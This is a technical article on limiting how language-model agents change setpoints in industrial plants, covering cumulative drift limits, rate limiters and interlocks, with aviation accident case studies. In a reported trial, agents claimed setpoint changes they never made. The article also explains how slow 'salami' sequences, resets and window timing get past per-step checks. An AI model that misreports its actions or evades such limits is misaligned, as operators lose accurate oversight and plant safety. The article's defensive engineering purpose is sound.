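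Spain's grid operator reported more abrupt voltage changes that autumn and linked them to sudden changes in generation schedules, although the voltage stayed within its permitted range. A draft resolution by the Spanish regulator CNMC, *Medidas urgentes para la estabilización de la tensión* (2025), proposed making more plants follow preset ramps at all times.

Ramps on each device make the total change more gradual, but they don't stop the changes from coinciding. The twenty agents could instead act at random moments within the minute, so that a 20 kW step arrived every three seconds on average. Demand would then rise more slowly, but it would reach the same level if all the heaters stayed on. A gateway that handles every reactor could also limit the combined change, for instance to 25 °C per minute across the site. ENTSO-E's 2019 report lists a comparable option for the grid, a limit on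 how much a market area's net position may change between trading periods. otgate's documentation describes rate limits only for individual tags. A combined limit also needs rules for sharing it, because otherwise the first five agents to take a full step would use it up and the other fifteen would have to wait.

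## Limits on total change over a longer period

Small steps also add up on a single setpoint. In an example from the otgate documentation on Glama, the setpoint starts at 50 °C and rises by 2.5 °C with each write.

| Requested setpoint | Change from the last value | Drift from 50 °C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C | Accepted |
| 55 °C | 2.5 °C | 5 °C | Accepted |
| 57.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 7.5 °C | Accepted |
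| 60 °C | 2.5 °C | 10 °C | Accepted |
| 62.5 °C | 2.5 °C | 12.5 °C | Refused |

A rate check uses only the second column, which is the same in every row, so it allows the fifth write just as it allowed the first. At one write every 30 seconds, an agent could reach 80 °C in twelve writes and less than six minutes. The cumulative limit uses the third column, so it rejects the fifth write.

The documentation calls such a series a "salami attack", but an agent with no hostile intent will also produce one if it raises the temperature slightly, finds that the yield improves and keeps repeating the step.

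The policy file gives the limit as two numbers, −10 and +10, which can differ in size. An engineer who worries only about overheating could write −40 and +10, which would let the agent lower the setpoint as far as the range allows.

### Net drift and total movement

otgate limits net drift, the distance between the new value and the old one, and ignores the route between them. An agent could therefore switch the setpoint between 50 and 55 °C once a minute for an hour. The drift would never exceed 5 °C, but the setpoint would travel 300 °C in total, and with the illustrative gain each switch would change the heater power by 40 percentage points.

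A limit on total movement, which adds up the size of every change, would soon stop constant switching, but it also penalises corrections. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, an agent raised a humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the top of its target band. The net drift was half a percentage point, while the total movement was one and a half. A plant needs separate limits on net drift and total movement to prevent both slow drift and constant switching.

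Limiting only the net change in either direction also permits a larger swing than the policy seems to allow. If the setpoint was 50 °C an hour ago, both 60 and 40 °C are within the limit, so an agent can lower the setpoint from 60 to 40 °C in four minutes. To prevent this, the check would have to limit the difference between the highest and lowest setpoints of the past hour.

### When the count starts again

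The effect of a cumulative limit depends on when old changes stop counting. With a **fixed window**, the gateway measures drift from the setpoint at the start of the current hour. With a **sliding window**, it measures from the value one hour before each request, as the reactor policy describes. With a **budget**, it measures from a baseline that only a person can change.

Suppose the setpoint has been at 40 °C all morning, and from 12:58 an agent raises it as fast as the checks allow, in steps of 5 °C at least a minute apart. The table shows how far the setpoint rises.

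| Time | Fixed window | Sliding window | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:59 | 50 °C | 50 °C | 50 °C |
| 13:01 | 60 °C | 50 °C | 50 °C |
| 13:59 | 60 °C | 60 °C | 50 °C |
| 14:01 | 70 °C | 60 °C | 50 °C |
| 14:59 | 70 °C | 70 °C | 50 °C |
| 15:01 | 80 °C | 70 °C | 50 °C |
| 15:59 | 80 °C | 80 °C | 50 °C |

The fixed window lets the setpoint rise by 20 °C in three minutes, twice the hourly limit, because the agent uses one hour's allowance just before 13:00 and the next hour's just after. This can also happen by accident, because a program that starts a large adjustment shortly before the hour will get both allowances.

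The main advantage of a fixed window is that it needs only one stored value. A sliding window needs a list of the writes accepted in the past hour and the value before them, but this list is short for a reactor setpoint. The list must survive a restart, because if the gateway loses it and takes the current setpoint as its new reference, the agent can move the setpoint another 10 °C after every crash. otgate's documentation describes a durable history only for the rate of change, and does not specify what the cumulative limit measures from after a restart.

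### How far a sliding window lets the value move

Let D be the limit, W the length of the window and T the time since the agent began. Assume that the setpoint had not moved for at least one window before that. Every value the agent writes lies within D of the value one window earlier. That value lies within D of the one a window before it, and so on back to the starting point. The chain has one link for every whole window in T and one more for the part left over, so the setpoint can move by at most

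D × (⌊T/W⌋ + 1)

where ⌊T/W⌋ is the number of whole windows elapsed. With D = 10 °C and W = 1 hour, the bound is 10 °C in the first hour and reaches 40 °C after three hours. That is the full width of the permitted range. The rate check adds one minute, because the last 10 °C needs two steps. For a fixed window, the number in brackets rises by one, because a period can touch one more window than it contains.

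The cumulative limit therefore slows the agent but does not cap the setpoint. The move from 40 to 80 °C takes about three hours with both limits, compared with seven minutes with the rate check alone. The value range stops the setpoint at 80 °C.

A shorter window with the same average rate reduces the first burst. A limit of 5 °C per half hour also averages 10 °C per hour, but it allows only 5 °C at the start, and the full 40 °C takes three and a half hours. A limit of 10 °C per day would stretch the same change over three days but would also block many ordinary adjustments. A later section covers how to match the window to a slow plant.

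The three hours help only if someone notices the drift in that time. The reactor policy requires a person to approve every write, but that person would see eight requests of 5 °C each, spread over an afternoon and perhaps two shifts. None would look unusual compared with the previous value. The series would be much easier to notice if the approval screen also showed the setpoint at the start of the shift.

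A budget sets a firmer limit than the sliding window because the agent can move the setpoint by 10 °C and then no further, however long it waits, until someone resets the baseline. The total change therefore depends on how often people reset it. Three resets allow 40 °C, the same total that the sliding window allows over three hours. If an operator resets the budget out of habit, it works like a sliding window with a longer period.

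### How pilots' corrections reset MCAS

Two aircraft accidents show what can happen when software limits each step but starts again after a human correction. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX that tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle (a high angle of attack). According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser at a limited speed of 0.27 degrees per second and by no more than 2.5 degrees per activation.

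MCAS had no effective limit on how far a series of commands could move the stabiliser in total. If a pilot used the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser, MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS gave another nose-down command. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further increment, regardless of its current position.

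The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the design's assumption that crews would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim after each activation. If they did, every activation would start from the same position and the movements would not add up. But if a pilot undid only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, five activations would leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position, even though the pilot had responded to every one.

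On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack reading on the left side and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's report lists 26 automatic nose-down movements in about six and a half minutes after the flaps were up. For most of that time, the captain responded with several seconds of nose-up trim, and the recorded trim stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. After the first officer took over, his corrections lasted between one and four seconds, and four automatic movements took the trim from 5.4 to 0.3 units in less than 50 seconds. By then he was pulling on the control column with a force of 93 pounds.

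The missing limit was one cause among several. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The FAA also notes that the crew of the aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and reached their destination. Even so, the FAA treated the repeated commands as a safety problem in themselves. Its review also covers a second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian investigation was still open at the time of the review.

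Tests of single activations had not revealed the danger. A list of findings on the aviation site AirInsight states that Boeing's simulator tests for its hazard assessment never included an activation that ran to the full 2.5 degrees, and that repeated activations could produce more mis-trim than a pilot could counter with the control column. An engineer who watched a pilot struggle in a simulator in 2016 asked about repeated activations, according to CBS News's account of a congressional report. After the Lion Air crash, investigators and Boeing tested them. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing The Seattle Times, reports that two activations without a pilot's counteraction made the column "too heavy" to move.

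According to the FAA, Boeing's revised software limits the total of MCAS's nose-down commands during one period of high angle of attack to that of a single activation, at most 2.5 degrees. A pilot's trim input now only pauses MCAS, and the function resets only when the angle has fallen well below the threshold. Boeing also added two protections that don't depend on counting earlier commands. MCAS stops if the stabiliser passes a reference position, which leaves the pilot enough control through the column, and it ignores the angle-of-attack readings if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

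A gateway could have the original fault if it took a new reference whenever an operator changed the setpoint, because even a correction would let the agent raise the setpoint 10 °C above the corrected value. Suppose an agent with a bad temperature reading raises a reactor's setpoint from 50 to 60 °C and an operator lowers it to 58 °C. If 58 °C becomes the new reference, the agent can go to 68 °C. If the operator then lowers the setpoint to 66 °C, the agent can go to 76 °C.

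If the limit keeps its old reference after an operator deliberately moves the reactor from 50 to 75 °C, a sliding window still permits the agent only 40 to 60 °C for the next hour. A rate check that reads the live setpoint would refuse the jump back down, so the agent could write nothing. This lockout is inconvenient but much safer than an automatic reset. If the operator wants the agent to continue from 75 °C, a separate command can set the new reference.

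### Adding up small deviations

An agent that raises the setpoint by 5 °C every hour uses only half of the cumulative limit and still crosses the whole range in seven hours. Engineers who look for faults in machines have a test for slow changes of this kind, the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which comes from quality control in factories. It keeps a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest deviation from the expected value and k is a small deviation that the engineer accepts as normal. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. When the total exceeds a threshold h, the test raises an alarm. A second total, with −xₙ in place of xₙ, detects deviations in the other direction.

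In fault detection, x is usually the difference between a measured value and a prediction. If a reactor thermometer is read once a minute and is always 0.5 °C too high, no single reading looks alarming. With k = 0.2 °C and a threshold of h = 3 °C, the total grows by 0.3 °C each minute and passes the threshold at the eleventh reading.

For the setpoint, x can be the net change over each hour. With illustrative values of k = 2 °C and h = 10 °C, the agent that adds 5 °C per hour brings the total to 3, 6, 9 and then 12 °C, so the alarm comes in the fourth hour, after a rise of 20 °C. A single change of 10 °C brings the total to 8 °C, which falls back to zero over four hours with no further change, without an alarm. After the first of those hours, part of the change still remains in the total and counts towards the next one, whereas a one-hour sliding window would have dropped it completely.

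The arithmetic is similar to that of the allowance check, except that a fall in the setpoint reduces the upward total, whereas a change in either direction uses up some of the allowance.

The test can also miss a slow change. An agent that adds exactly 2 °C per hour never raises the total above zero, yet it crosses the range in 20 hours. A smaller k would catch it but would also produce more false alarms from ordinary adjustments, so the test is better suited to alerting a person than to refusing writes.

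### A cumulative limit on a working plant

The trial by Joo and Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research is rare evidence of how language-model agents behave under a cumulative limit on real equipment. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A PLC controls its main units, which are commercial products, and several research groups use the plant every day. Every command had to pass the safety layer described earlier.

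Each run allowed one setpoint. The agents had two tasks.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success |
| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7% | Supply-air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs | 8 | 6 |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 | 4 |
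| Time from the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

The agents reached the band in 12 of 14 runs. The two failures were the runs that began with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended after 41 minutes. Neither run shows whether the target could be reached.

The setpoint change may not fully explain the four successes in the temperature task. The safety layer allowed a cumulative change of 3 °C in the supply-air setpoint, which should eventually warm the chamber by 0.45 to 0.6 °C. If the chamber responded as a simple lag with its stated time constant of about three hours, it would warm by less than 0.2 °C within 65 minutes. Yet its 30-minute average temperature had risen by at least 0.3 °C. Either the chamber responds faster at first than a simple lag, or something else was warming it too. A comparison run with an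 unchanged setpoint would have helped to settle this, but the paper reports none.

The cumulative limit also got in the way of a legitimate task. The permitted range of 6 °C would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit reduced this to about 0.5 °C. An agent told to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C could therefore enter the target band but probably not reach 0.6 °C. Nobody had told the agents the limit, which may explain why one of them kept asking until five refusals in a row ended its run. Before giving an agent a goal, an operator should check whether the limits allow the agent to reach it.

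The cumulative limit accounted for nine of the 25 refusals among the 61 commands. Most of the other refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not have permission to change. Three of these named the desiccant rotor (a wheel that dries the air), one named the fan, and the rest named the chilled water. Two further commands named setpoints that the plant does not expose for writing, and the system rejected them before they reached the layer. In one run, the agent tried to change the rotor setpoint, was refused, and changed the permitted humidity setpoint ten seconds later.

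The hourly limit, the waiting time and the value range never blocked a command, and nobody wrote values to the plant by hand during a run, so the trial provides little evidence about those rules. It covers one plant, two tasks and two models, with a few runs in each setting, and Joo and Kim describe the live runs as exploratory. No agent was trying to do harm. Because the layer was active throughout, the trial doesn't show what the 25 refused commands would have done to the plant.

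The trial gives a strong reason to count changes from the gateway's own record, because agents reported setpoint changes that they never made. Joo and Kim also measured the share of the agents' factual claims that had no support in the readings and tool results of the same turn. This share was 24 to 68% per run for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and 4 to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took plant readings in every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges that scored these claims, but the other judge's figures followed the same pattern from run to run.

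In two of the GLM-5.2 runs, the test program put the current readings into every prompt and asked again when the model answered without a tool call. The unsupported share was 31 to 38% in these runs, compared with 47 to 59% in similar runs without this help, though the runs with help were also shorter. If a cumulative limit relied on the agent's own account, changes that never happened would count toward it and real ones could be missed.

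## Rate limiters that reshape a command

A gateway that refuses a write leaves the setpoint unchanged, but a control system can also carry out a modified version of the request. If the reactor's setpoint is 50 °C and an agent requests 78 °C, the system can cut the change to the largest permitted step, or it can keep 78 °C as the target and move the setpoint towards it at 5 °C per minute. A function that ramps the setpoint like this is called a rate limiter and usually runs in the PLC.

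The table assumes that the agent writes only once and that the limit allows a step of 5 °C straight away.

| Response | Setpoint after 1 minute | Setpoint after 10 minutes | What the reply should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 °C | 50 °C | The reason, and the largest change now allowed |
| Cut | 55 °C | 55 °C | The value in force, 55 °C |
| Ramp | 55 °C | 78 °C | The target, the present setpoint and the time of arrival |

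A refusal is the easiest response to report correctly, because nothing in the plant has changed. If an agent misreports it, one reading of the setpoint is enough to correct the mistake.

A cut is riskier if the tool replies only that the write succeeded. The agent then expects a reactor at 78 °C, and when the temperature settles at 55 °C it may conclude that the heater is faulty. Cutting can also produce combinations of settings that nobody requested. For example, an agent may raise the temperature and the feed rate together because the faster feed needs a hotter reactor. If the system cuts only the temperature, the reactor runs at 55 °C with the full feed. A ramp has the same problem until it reaches its target.

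A ramp gives the setpoint two values, the target and the value the control loop currently follows. One second after the write, the target tag reads 78 °C, but the value the loop follows has moved by less than 0.1 °C. An agent that reads only the target may think the change is complete. If it reads only the current value, it may think the write failed and ask for 80 °C to compensate, and the ramp will then continue to 80 °C. The tool should therefore return both values.

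### What happens on each scan

Let v be the target, s the present setpoint, τ the time since the limiter last ran, and R₊ and R₋ the permitted rates up and down. On each scan the limiter does the following:

1. Work out τ.
2. If v is above s, raise s by v − s or by R₊τ, whichever is smaller.
3. If v is below s, lower s by s − v or by R₋τ, whichever is smaller.
4. Store the new s for the next scan.

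At 5 °C per minute and one scan every 100 milliseconds, each step is about 0.008 °C.

Rockwell Automation's *Rate Limiter (RLIM)* describes a rate-limiting instruction for the company's PLCs. The instruction's inputs IncRate and DecRate set the maximum rates of increase and decrease in units per second, so a limit of 5 °C per minute is entered as 0.0833. An engineer who entered 5 by mistake would let the setpoint cross the whole range from 40 to 80 °C in eight seconds.

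Both rates default to zero, and the instruction also replaces a negative rate with zero. A rate of zero prevents movement in that direction. The short code example in the documentation sets only IncRate. If an engineer copied it without setting DecRate elsewhere, the reactor's setpoint could rise but never fall.

The limit does not apply on the first scan, when the instruction copies its input to its output. If the target tag holds 78 °C when the PLC starts, the setpoint begins at 78 °C. The program should load a safe target before the first scan. The instruction also has no status bit to show that it is limiting, so a program has to compare the input with the output to detect limiting.

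The limiter's accuracy depends on τ, which the instruction calls DeltaT. Rockwell Automation's *Timing Modes* describes three ways to obtain it.

| Mode | Source of the time step | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | The task's fixed period or, in a task without one, the time since the last execution | A skipped or repeated execution disturbs the ramp |
| Oversample | A number supplied by the program | A wrong number makes the rate wrong in the same proportion |
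| Real-time sampling | The difference between two timestamps from an input module | The program misses an update, or a timestamp is invalid |

In a task with a fixed period, the instruction counts one period each time it runs, so if the program runs it twice in a scan, the setpoint moves at twice the permitted rate. In a task without a fixed period, the controller measures the elapsed time and drops any fraction of a millisecond. A scan of 10.5 milliseconds therefore counts as 10, and the ramp runs about 5% slow.

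In real-time sampling mode, the RTSMissed bit turns on when the time step differs from the expected one by more than a millisecond, a sign that the program isn't reading every update. This warning doesn't stop the ramp, but an invalid timestamp stops the calculation. In oversample mode, an invalid step sets DeltaT to zero, so the limiting formula isn't applied, because it requires DeltaT to be above zero. A frozen setpoint is fairly harmless while the reactor is warming up but dangerous if someone is trying to cool it.

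### A ramp continues without the agent

At 5 °C per minute, the ramp from 50 to 78 °C takes 5.6 minutes. The agent needs to write only once. If it crashes a second later, loses its connection or moves on to another task, the setpoint still climbs to 78 °C.

When a rate check refuses large steps, an agent has to keep writing to move the setpoint, so the change stops if the agent crashes. A ramp keeps moving the setpoint toward its target unless someone stops it. If the agent notices its mistake after two minutes, the setpoint is already at 60 °C.

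The reactor policy's interlock would not stop this ramp. It blocks new writes during an emergency shutdown, but the gateway had already accepted the write that started the ramp. The interlock would even block the agent's attempt to lower the target. The PLC therefore also needs logic to stop the ramp.

RLIM has no hold input. Switching off the instruction's EnableIn input stops the output from updating, but the old target remains and the ramp resumes when the input comes back on. In a task without a fixed period, the first time step after an eight-minute hold would also be eight minutes long by Rockwell's definition, enough for a jump of 40 °C. Keeping the limiter running and copying the present setpoint into the target is safer because it cancels the rest of the ramp. The PLC could do this automatically when it has received nothing from the agent for 30 seconds. The setpoint would then move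 by at most 2.5 °C after the connection failed.

### The delay in a feedback loop

So far the target has been a fixed number. If an agent instead keeps adjusting the target in response to the reactor's temperature, the limiter becomes part of a feedback loop and delays the agent's corrections.

Suppose the target swings above and below 60 °C as a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. Its distance from 60 °C is A sin ωt, and its rate of change is Aω cos ωt. The fastest change is therefore Aω, and the limiter begins to distort the signal when

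Aω > R

where R is the permitted rate in both directions. With an amplitude of 10 °C and a period of 300 seconds, Aω is 0.209 °C per second, or about 12.6 °C per minute. This is two and a half times the limit. At the same period, a swing of up to about 4 °C either way would pass unchanged.

*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) derives the size and delay of the output when the limiter can't keep up. The setpoint always moves at its maximum rate, up and then down, so it traces a triangle wave. It travels 12.5 °C in each half-period of 150 seconds, which gives an amplitude of 6.25 °C instead of 10 °C.

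The delay follows from the moment at which the setpoint turns round. The limiter keeps raising the setpoint until it meets the target, which has already begun to fall. At that moment both are 6.25 °C above the middle. If φ is the part of the cycle that has passed since the target's peak, then

10 cos φ = 6.25

and φ is about 51 degrees, where a full cycle is 360. The setpoint therefore goes on rising for 43 seconds after the agent has begun to lower the target.

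Larger swings increase the delay. If the target swings by 20 °C either way, the setpoint still moves by only 6.25 °C, but the lag grows to about 72 degrees. An agent that sees little response and makes bigger corrections delays the response further each time.

A feedback loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate before its corrections come so late that they reinforce the oscillation. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the aircraft manufacturer Saab, the flight control system of a modern unstable fighter typically provides 45 degrees. The 51 degrees of lag in the example would exceed that, but the comparison is rough because the limiter also shrinks the signal, which can itself stabilize or destabilize the loop. Klyde considers the added lag the dominant effect.

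A limiter on the heater power would delay the PLC's own temperature loop, but a limiter on the setpoint doesn't, because the loop still compares the setpoint with the measured value on every scan.

### Windup

The delay also causes integrator windup if the program that adjusts the setpoint adds up its past errors, as many controllers do. While the limiter holds the setpoint back, the error persists and the sum keeps growing.

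Suppose such a program is trying to bring the reactor to 60 °C, measures 50 °C, and raises its target by 1 °C per minute for each degree of error. The target rises by 10 °C per minute and the setpoint by only 5. If the reactor has barely warmed after three minutes, the target is 80 °C and the setpoint is 65 °C. An operator now tells the program to cool the reactor to 40 °C. The target starts to fall by 10 °C per minute, but it is still above the setpoint, so the setpoint rises for another minute and reaches 70 °C before it starts to fall.

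The standard cure is to let the program know what the limiter is doing. The simplest version stops adding up the error while the limiter is active. Another version, called back-calculation, pulls the target towards the actual setpoint:

rate of change of v = kₑe + (s − v)/T

Here e is the error, kₑ is the program's gain (1 per minute in the example) and T is a short time that the engineer chooses. With T = 12 seconds, the target settles about 1 °C above the rising setpoint instead of 15 °C above it. When the operator asks for cooling, the setpoint starts to fall within about four seconds.

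A language-model agent can cause the same overshoot without an integrator if it raises its target whenever the temperature fails to respond. Showing the agent both the current setpoint and the target gives it the information that back-calculation uses, but the agent can still ignore it.

### Oscillation in aircraft

The best-documented cases of this delay come from aircraft, whose hydraulic actuators can move control surfaces only at a limited rate. On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen, a Saab fighter, crashed during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes how the pilot rolled out of a slow turn with the stick briefly hard right. The aircraft rolled further than he expected. When he corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum rate.

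From then on the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. The pilot's corrections no longer matched its motion, and the aircraft began to oscillate in roll and pitch. It was out of control about 2.5 seconds after it began to leave the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor, but one woman spent around three weeks in hospital with burns.

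The Gripen had a warning that came on when its control surfaces had been moving at their maximum rate for some time. Its developers had delayed all warnings by about a second to suppress false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each warning. The pilot received the control-surface warning when it was too late to recover.

The investigators blamed an imbalance in the whole control system, which let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver. The stick allowed large, fast movements, and the pilot had also exceeded the display's limit on angle of attack. According to Klyde, rate limiting can trigger an oscillation, but an oscillation can also drive the surfaces to their maximum rate, and severe rate limiting can occur without any oscillation.

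Even brief rate limiting can make a system harder to control. In Saab's landing simulations, control became extremely demanding once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task at their maximum rate. Reactors change far more slowly than fighters, and many are stable without constant correction. The closest parallel to the fighter is a reaction that releases more heat as it warms, because late cooling lets the temperature climb further.

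Tests with small commands can miss the problem. The X-15, an American rocket plane, oscillated severely as it came in to land on its first flight in 1959. Klyde applied several standard criteria to a model of the aircraft without the rate limit, and all of them indicated that it would not be prone to such oscillations. For the same reason, an agent that performs well with setpoint changes of 1 or 2 °C may behave quite differently with large ones.

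Saab kept the rate limits but changed how the software handled them. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe software limiters that keep commands within what the hydraulics can follow, and a way to compensate for the lag these limiters add. FlightGlobal reports that a later version of the Gripen's software had 11 filters, which limited stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum rate and removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed a command.

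### When the limit slows a protective action

Suppose the same limit applies in both directions, the reactor is at 78 °C and starting to overheat, and an operator or agent requests a setpoint of 40 °C. A rate check refuses the request and leaves the setpoint at 78 °C. A cut lowers the setpoint to 73 °C. A ramp is the best of the three here because it reaches 40 °C, but it takes 7.6 minutes, which may be too slow.

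The heater responds before the ramp ends. With the illustrative gain of 8 percentage points per degree and a heater running at 40% power, the setpoint has to fall 5 °C below the measured temperature before the heater turns off. If the temperature stays at 78 °C, this takes a minute. If the same loop also opens a cooling valve with the same gain, the valve is fully open only after three and a half minutes. Without the limiter, the heater would turn off immediately and the valve would open fully as fast as it could move.

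The simpler remedy is to set a separate rate for each direction. With RLIM's DecRate set to 1 °C per second and IncRate left at 5 °C per minute, the setpoint falls from 78 to 40 °C in 38 seconds. But this works only if one direction is always safer. Rapid cooling can crack a glass-lined vessel. It can also slow the reaction while the feed continues, so unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once.

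Unequal rates also shift the average of a signal that swings quickly. In the earlier example, with a swing of 10 °C either way every 300 seconds, the setpoint would follow each fall but lag behind each rise, so its average would be about 3 °C below the average target.

The alternative is a separate path for protective commands. An operator, or an agent with permission, could send a "cool now" command that carries no number. The PLC would then turn off the heater and open the cooling valve in a sequence an engineer had planned, including whether to stop the feed. The sender can't choose a wrong temperature, and ordinary setpoint changes keep their strict limit. This takes more engineering than adding a second rate limit, and a false command can still spoil a batch. Such a command may also need exemption from other checks, which a later section covers.

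The path should not depend on equipment that ordinary commands can fully occupy. In the Gripen, the pilot and the automatic stabilisation moved the same control surfaces. As the nose rose, the stabilisation needed faster corrections than the surfaces could make, and the investigators stressed that an unstable aircraft must always have some control authority left for stabilisation. For a reactor, this supports having a cooling valve that the agent's normal commands cannot move.

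RLIM's ByPass input makes the output equal to the input at once, whatever value the input holds. If the target tag still contains 78 °C, switching on the bypass sends the setpoint straight to 78 °C. To use the bypass as a protective path, the program has to write the safe value to the input first, and it should not let an agent write to ByPass at all. When the bypass ends, limiting resumes from the safe value without a jump, but if the program then reconnects the agent's old target, the setpoint starts to climb back to 78 °C.

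## How interlocks block or override a command

Rate checks and rate limiters respond to the size and timing of a request, whereas an interlock responds to the state of the plant. While its condition holds, an interlock therefore treats a request for 51 °C the same as one for 80 °C.

Engineers use the word "interlock" for several functions that differ mainly in what happens when the condition that triggered them clears. ICARUS, a neutrino detector at the US laboratory Fermilab, has a cooling system that keeps two large containers of liquid argon cold. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (Abd Alrahman, Abratenko and colleagues, 2025) describes three classes of software interlock in that system: start interlocks, temporary stops and full stops. All three override any automatic or manual request, so neither a program nor an operator can start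 a pump while one is active.

ICARUS also has a hardware interlock that drives equipment to a set state, an action engineers often call a trip. If the argon gas pressure reaches 150 millibars above atmospheric, two vent valves on each container act to hold it there, and a larger valve opens at 175. If the pressure still reaches 200, a separate pair of pressure switches quickly opens the large valve through its actuator.

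The table applies the four kinds to the reactor, with made-up conditions.

| Kind | While the condition holds | When it clears | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start condition | Equipment that is off stays off | A new start command works | The heater can't start while the stirrer is off |
| Temporary stop | Equipment stops | It restarts by itself | The feed pump stops while the vessel is too full |
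| Full stop | Equipment stops | It stays off until a person acknowledges the stop | The feed pump stops after a suspected leak |
| Trip | Outputs go to preset values | They usually stay there until a reset | At 85 °C the heater turns off and the cooling valve opens |

A temporary stop suits conditions that come and go in normal operation, but the restart can surprise people. Suppose an agent starts the feed pump, the level interlock stops it, and the agent moves on to another task. Twenty minutes later the level falls and the pump restarts on the original command, which may no longer be appropriate.

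ICARUS uses a full stop when the cause needs a person's attention. If sensors detect a lack of oxygen or a loss of insulating vacuum, argon may be leaking and collecting at the bottom of the building, so the argon pumps stop and stay off until someone acknowledges the fault. A loss of vacuum around the pump lines both stops the pumps and speeds up the air extraction.

### Latches and reset thresholds

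An interlock latches if it stays active after its condition has gone. A latching trip for the reactor could follow three rules on every scan of the PLC:

1. If the measured temperature is 85 °C or more, set the latch.
2. If the temperature is below 82 °C and a reset request has arrived, clear the latch.
3. While the latch is set, send 0% to the heater and 100% to the cooling valve. Otherwise, send the values that the control loop has calculated.

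The third rule is the override. The loop keeps calculating, and an agent may still be able to change the setpoint, but neither the calculation nor the new setpoint affects the heater.

The two thresholds prevent rapid switching. With a single threshold of 85 °C and no latch, a reactor near that temperature with sensor noise of ±0.2 °C could turn its heater on and off many times a minute. A latch would stop the switching, but with a single threshold someone could reset the trip at 84.9 °C and it could trip again on the next scan. The reset threshold is 3 °C lower than the trip threshold, so the reactor must cool noticeably before a reset works.

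The latch gives someone time to find out why the reactor overheated. If an agent can send the reset request, it can repeat the request until the temperature falls far enough, without anyone investigating the cause. Permission to reset should therefore be decided separately from permission to write setpoints. So should permission to disable an interlock, which ICARUS gives expert users through the operator screen. If a plant stores the disable switch as an ordinary tag, an agent's policy should not list that tag as writable.

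A reset can also bring back an old setpoint. Suppose the setpoint was 80 °C when the trip occurred and the reactor has since cooled to 50 °C. With the illustrative gain of 8 percentage points of heater power per degree, the 30 °C gap sends the heater to full power as soon as the latch clears. The trip logic should therefore also change the setpoint, for example to the current temperature.

Seino's *MAIN INJECTOR LCW (Low Conductivity Water) CONTROL SYSTEM* describes the controls for eighteen pumps that circulate cooling water for an accelerator at Fermilab. If a trip condition exists when an operator tries to start a pump, the program blocks and deletes the command. The operator must then remove the condition, clear the trip and send a new command. The same procedure applies when a running pump trips, so a pump never starts just because a fault has gone away.

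### Deliberate delays

The cooling-water system's program also delays some interlocks on purpose, by ignoring their trip conditions for the first 15 seconds after start-up. Seino doesn't give the reason, but a pump starting from rest has little pressure or flow, and a low-pressure trip without a delay could stop it at every start.

The pump has no protection against the ignored conditions during those 15 seconds, and each restart begins another 15 seconds without it. If an agent could clear the trip and restart the pump immediately, the pump could run without water most of the time. A minimum of ten minutes between starts, as in the earlier example of on/off commands, would limit the unprotected time to 15 seconds in every ten minutes.

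The second rule filters out brief disturbances. The program samples its signals, counts how often a trip condition is present, and stops the pumps only if the count within 15 seconds exceeds a limit. If it sampled once a second and the limit was ten, a continuous fault would trip the pumps at the eleventh sample, but a fault present at every other sample would be counted at most eight times and never trip them.

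An engineer has to allow for filter and valve delays when choosing the trip point. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 95 °C and can heat up by 20 °C per minute in the worst case. With a 15-second filter and a valve that takes 5 seconds to move, the temperature can rise 6.7 °C before the valve has finished moving. The trip point can then be no higher than about 88 °C, and it would have to be lower still to allow for heat stored in the vessel's jacket.

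### An emergency stop and a gateway that reads it

The reactor policy's interlock resembles a start condition because it refuses new writes but doesn't stop a change already under way, as with the ramp in the PLC. According to Glama, otgate's only interlock action so far is refusal.

The difference matters most in a slow process. Suppose an agent has raised the setpoint by 1 °C per minute, and the temperature follows with a time constant of 10 minutes. If R is the rate of the ramp, θ the time constant and t the time since the ramp began, the temperature trails the setpoint by

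Rθ(1 − e^(−t/θ))

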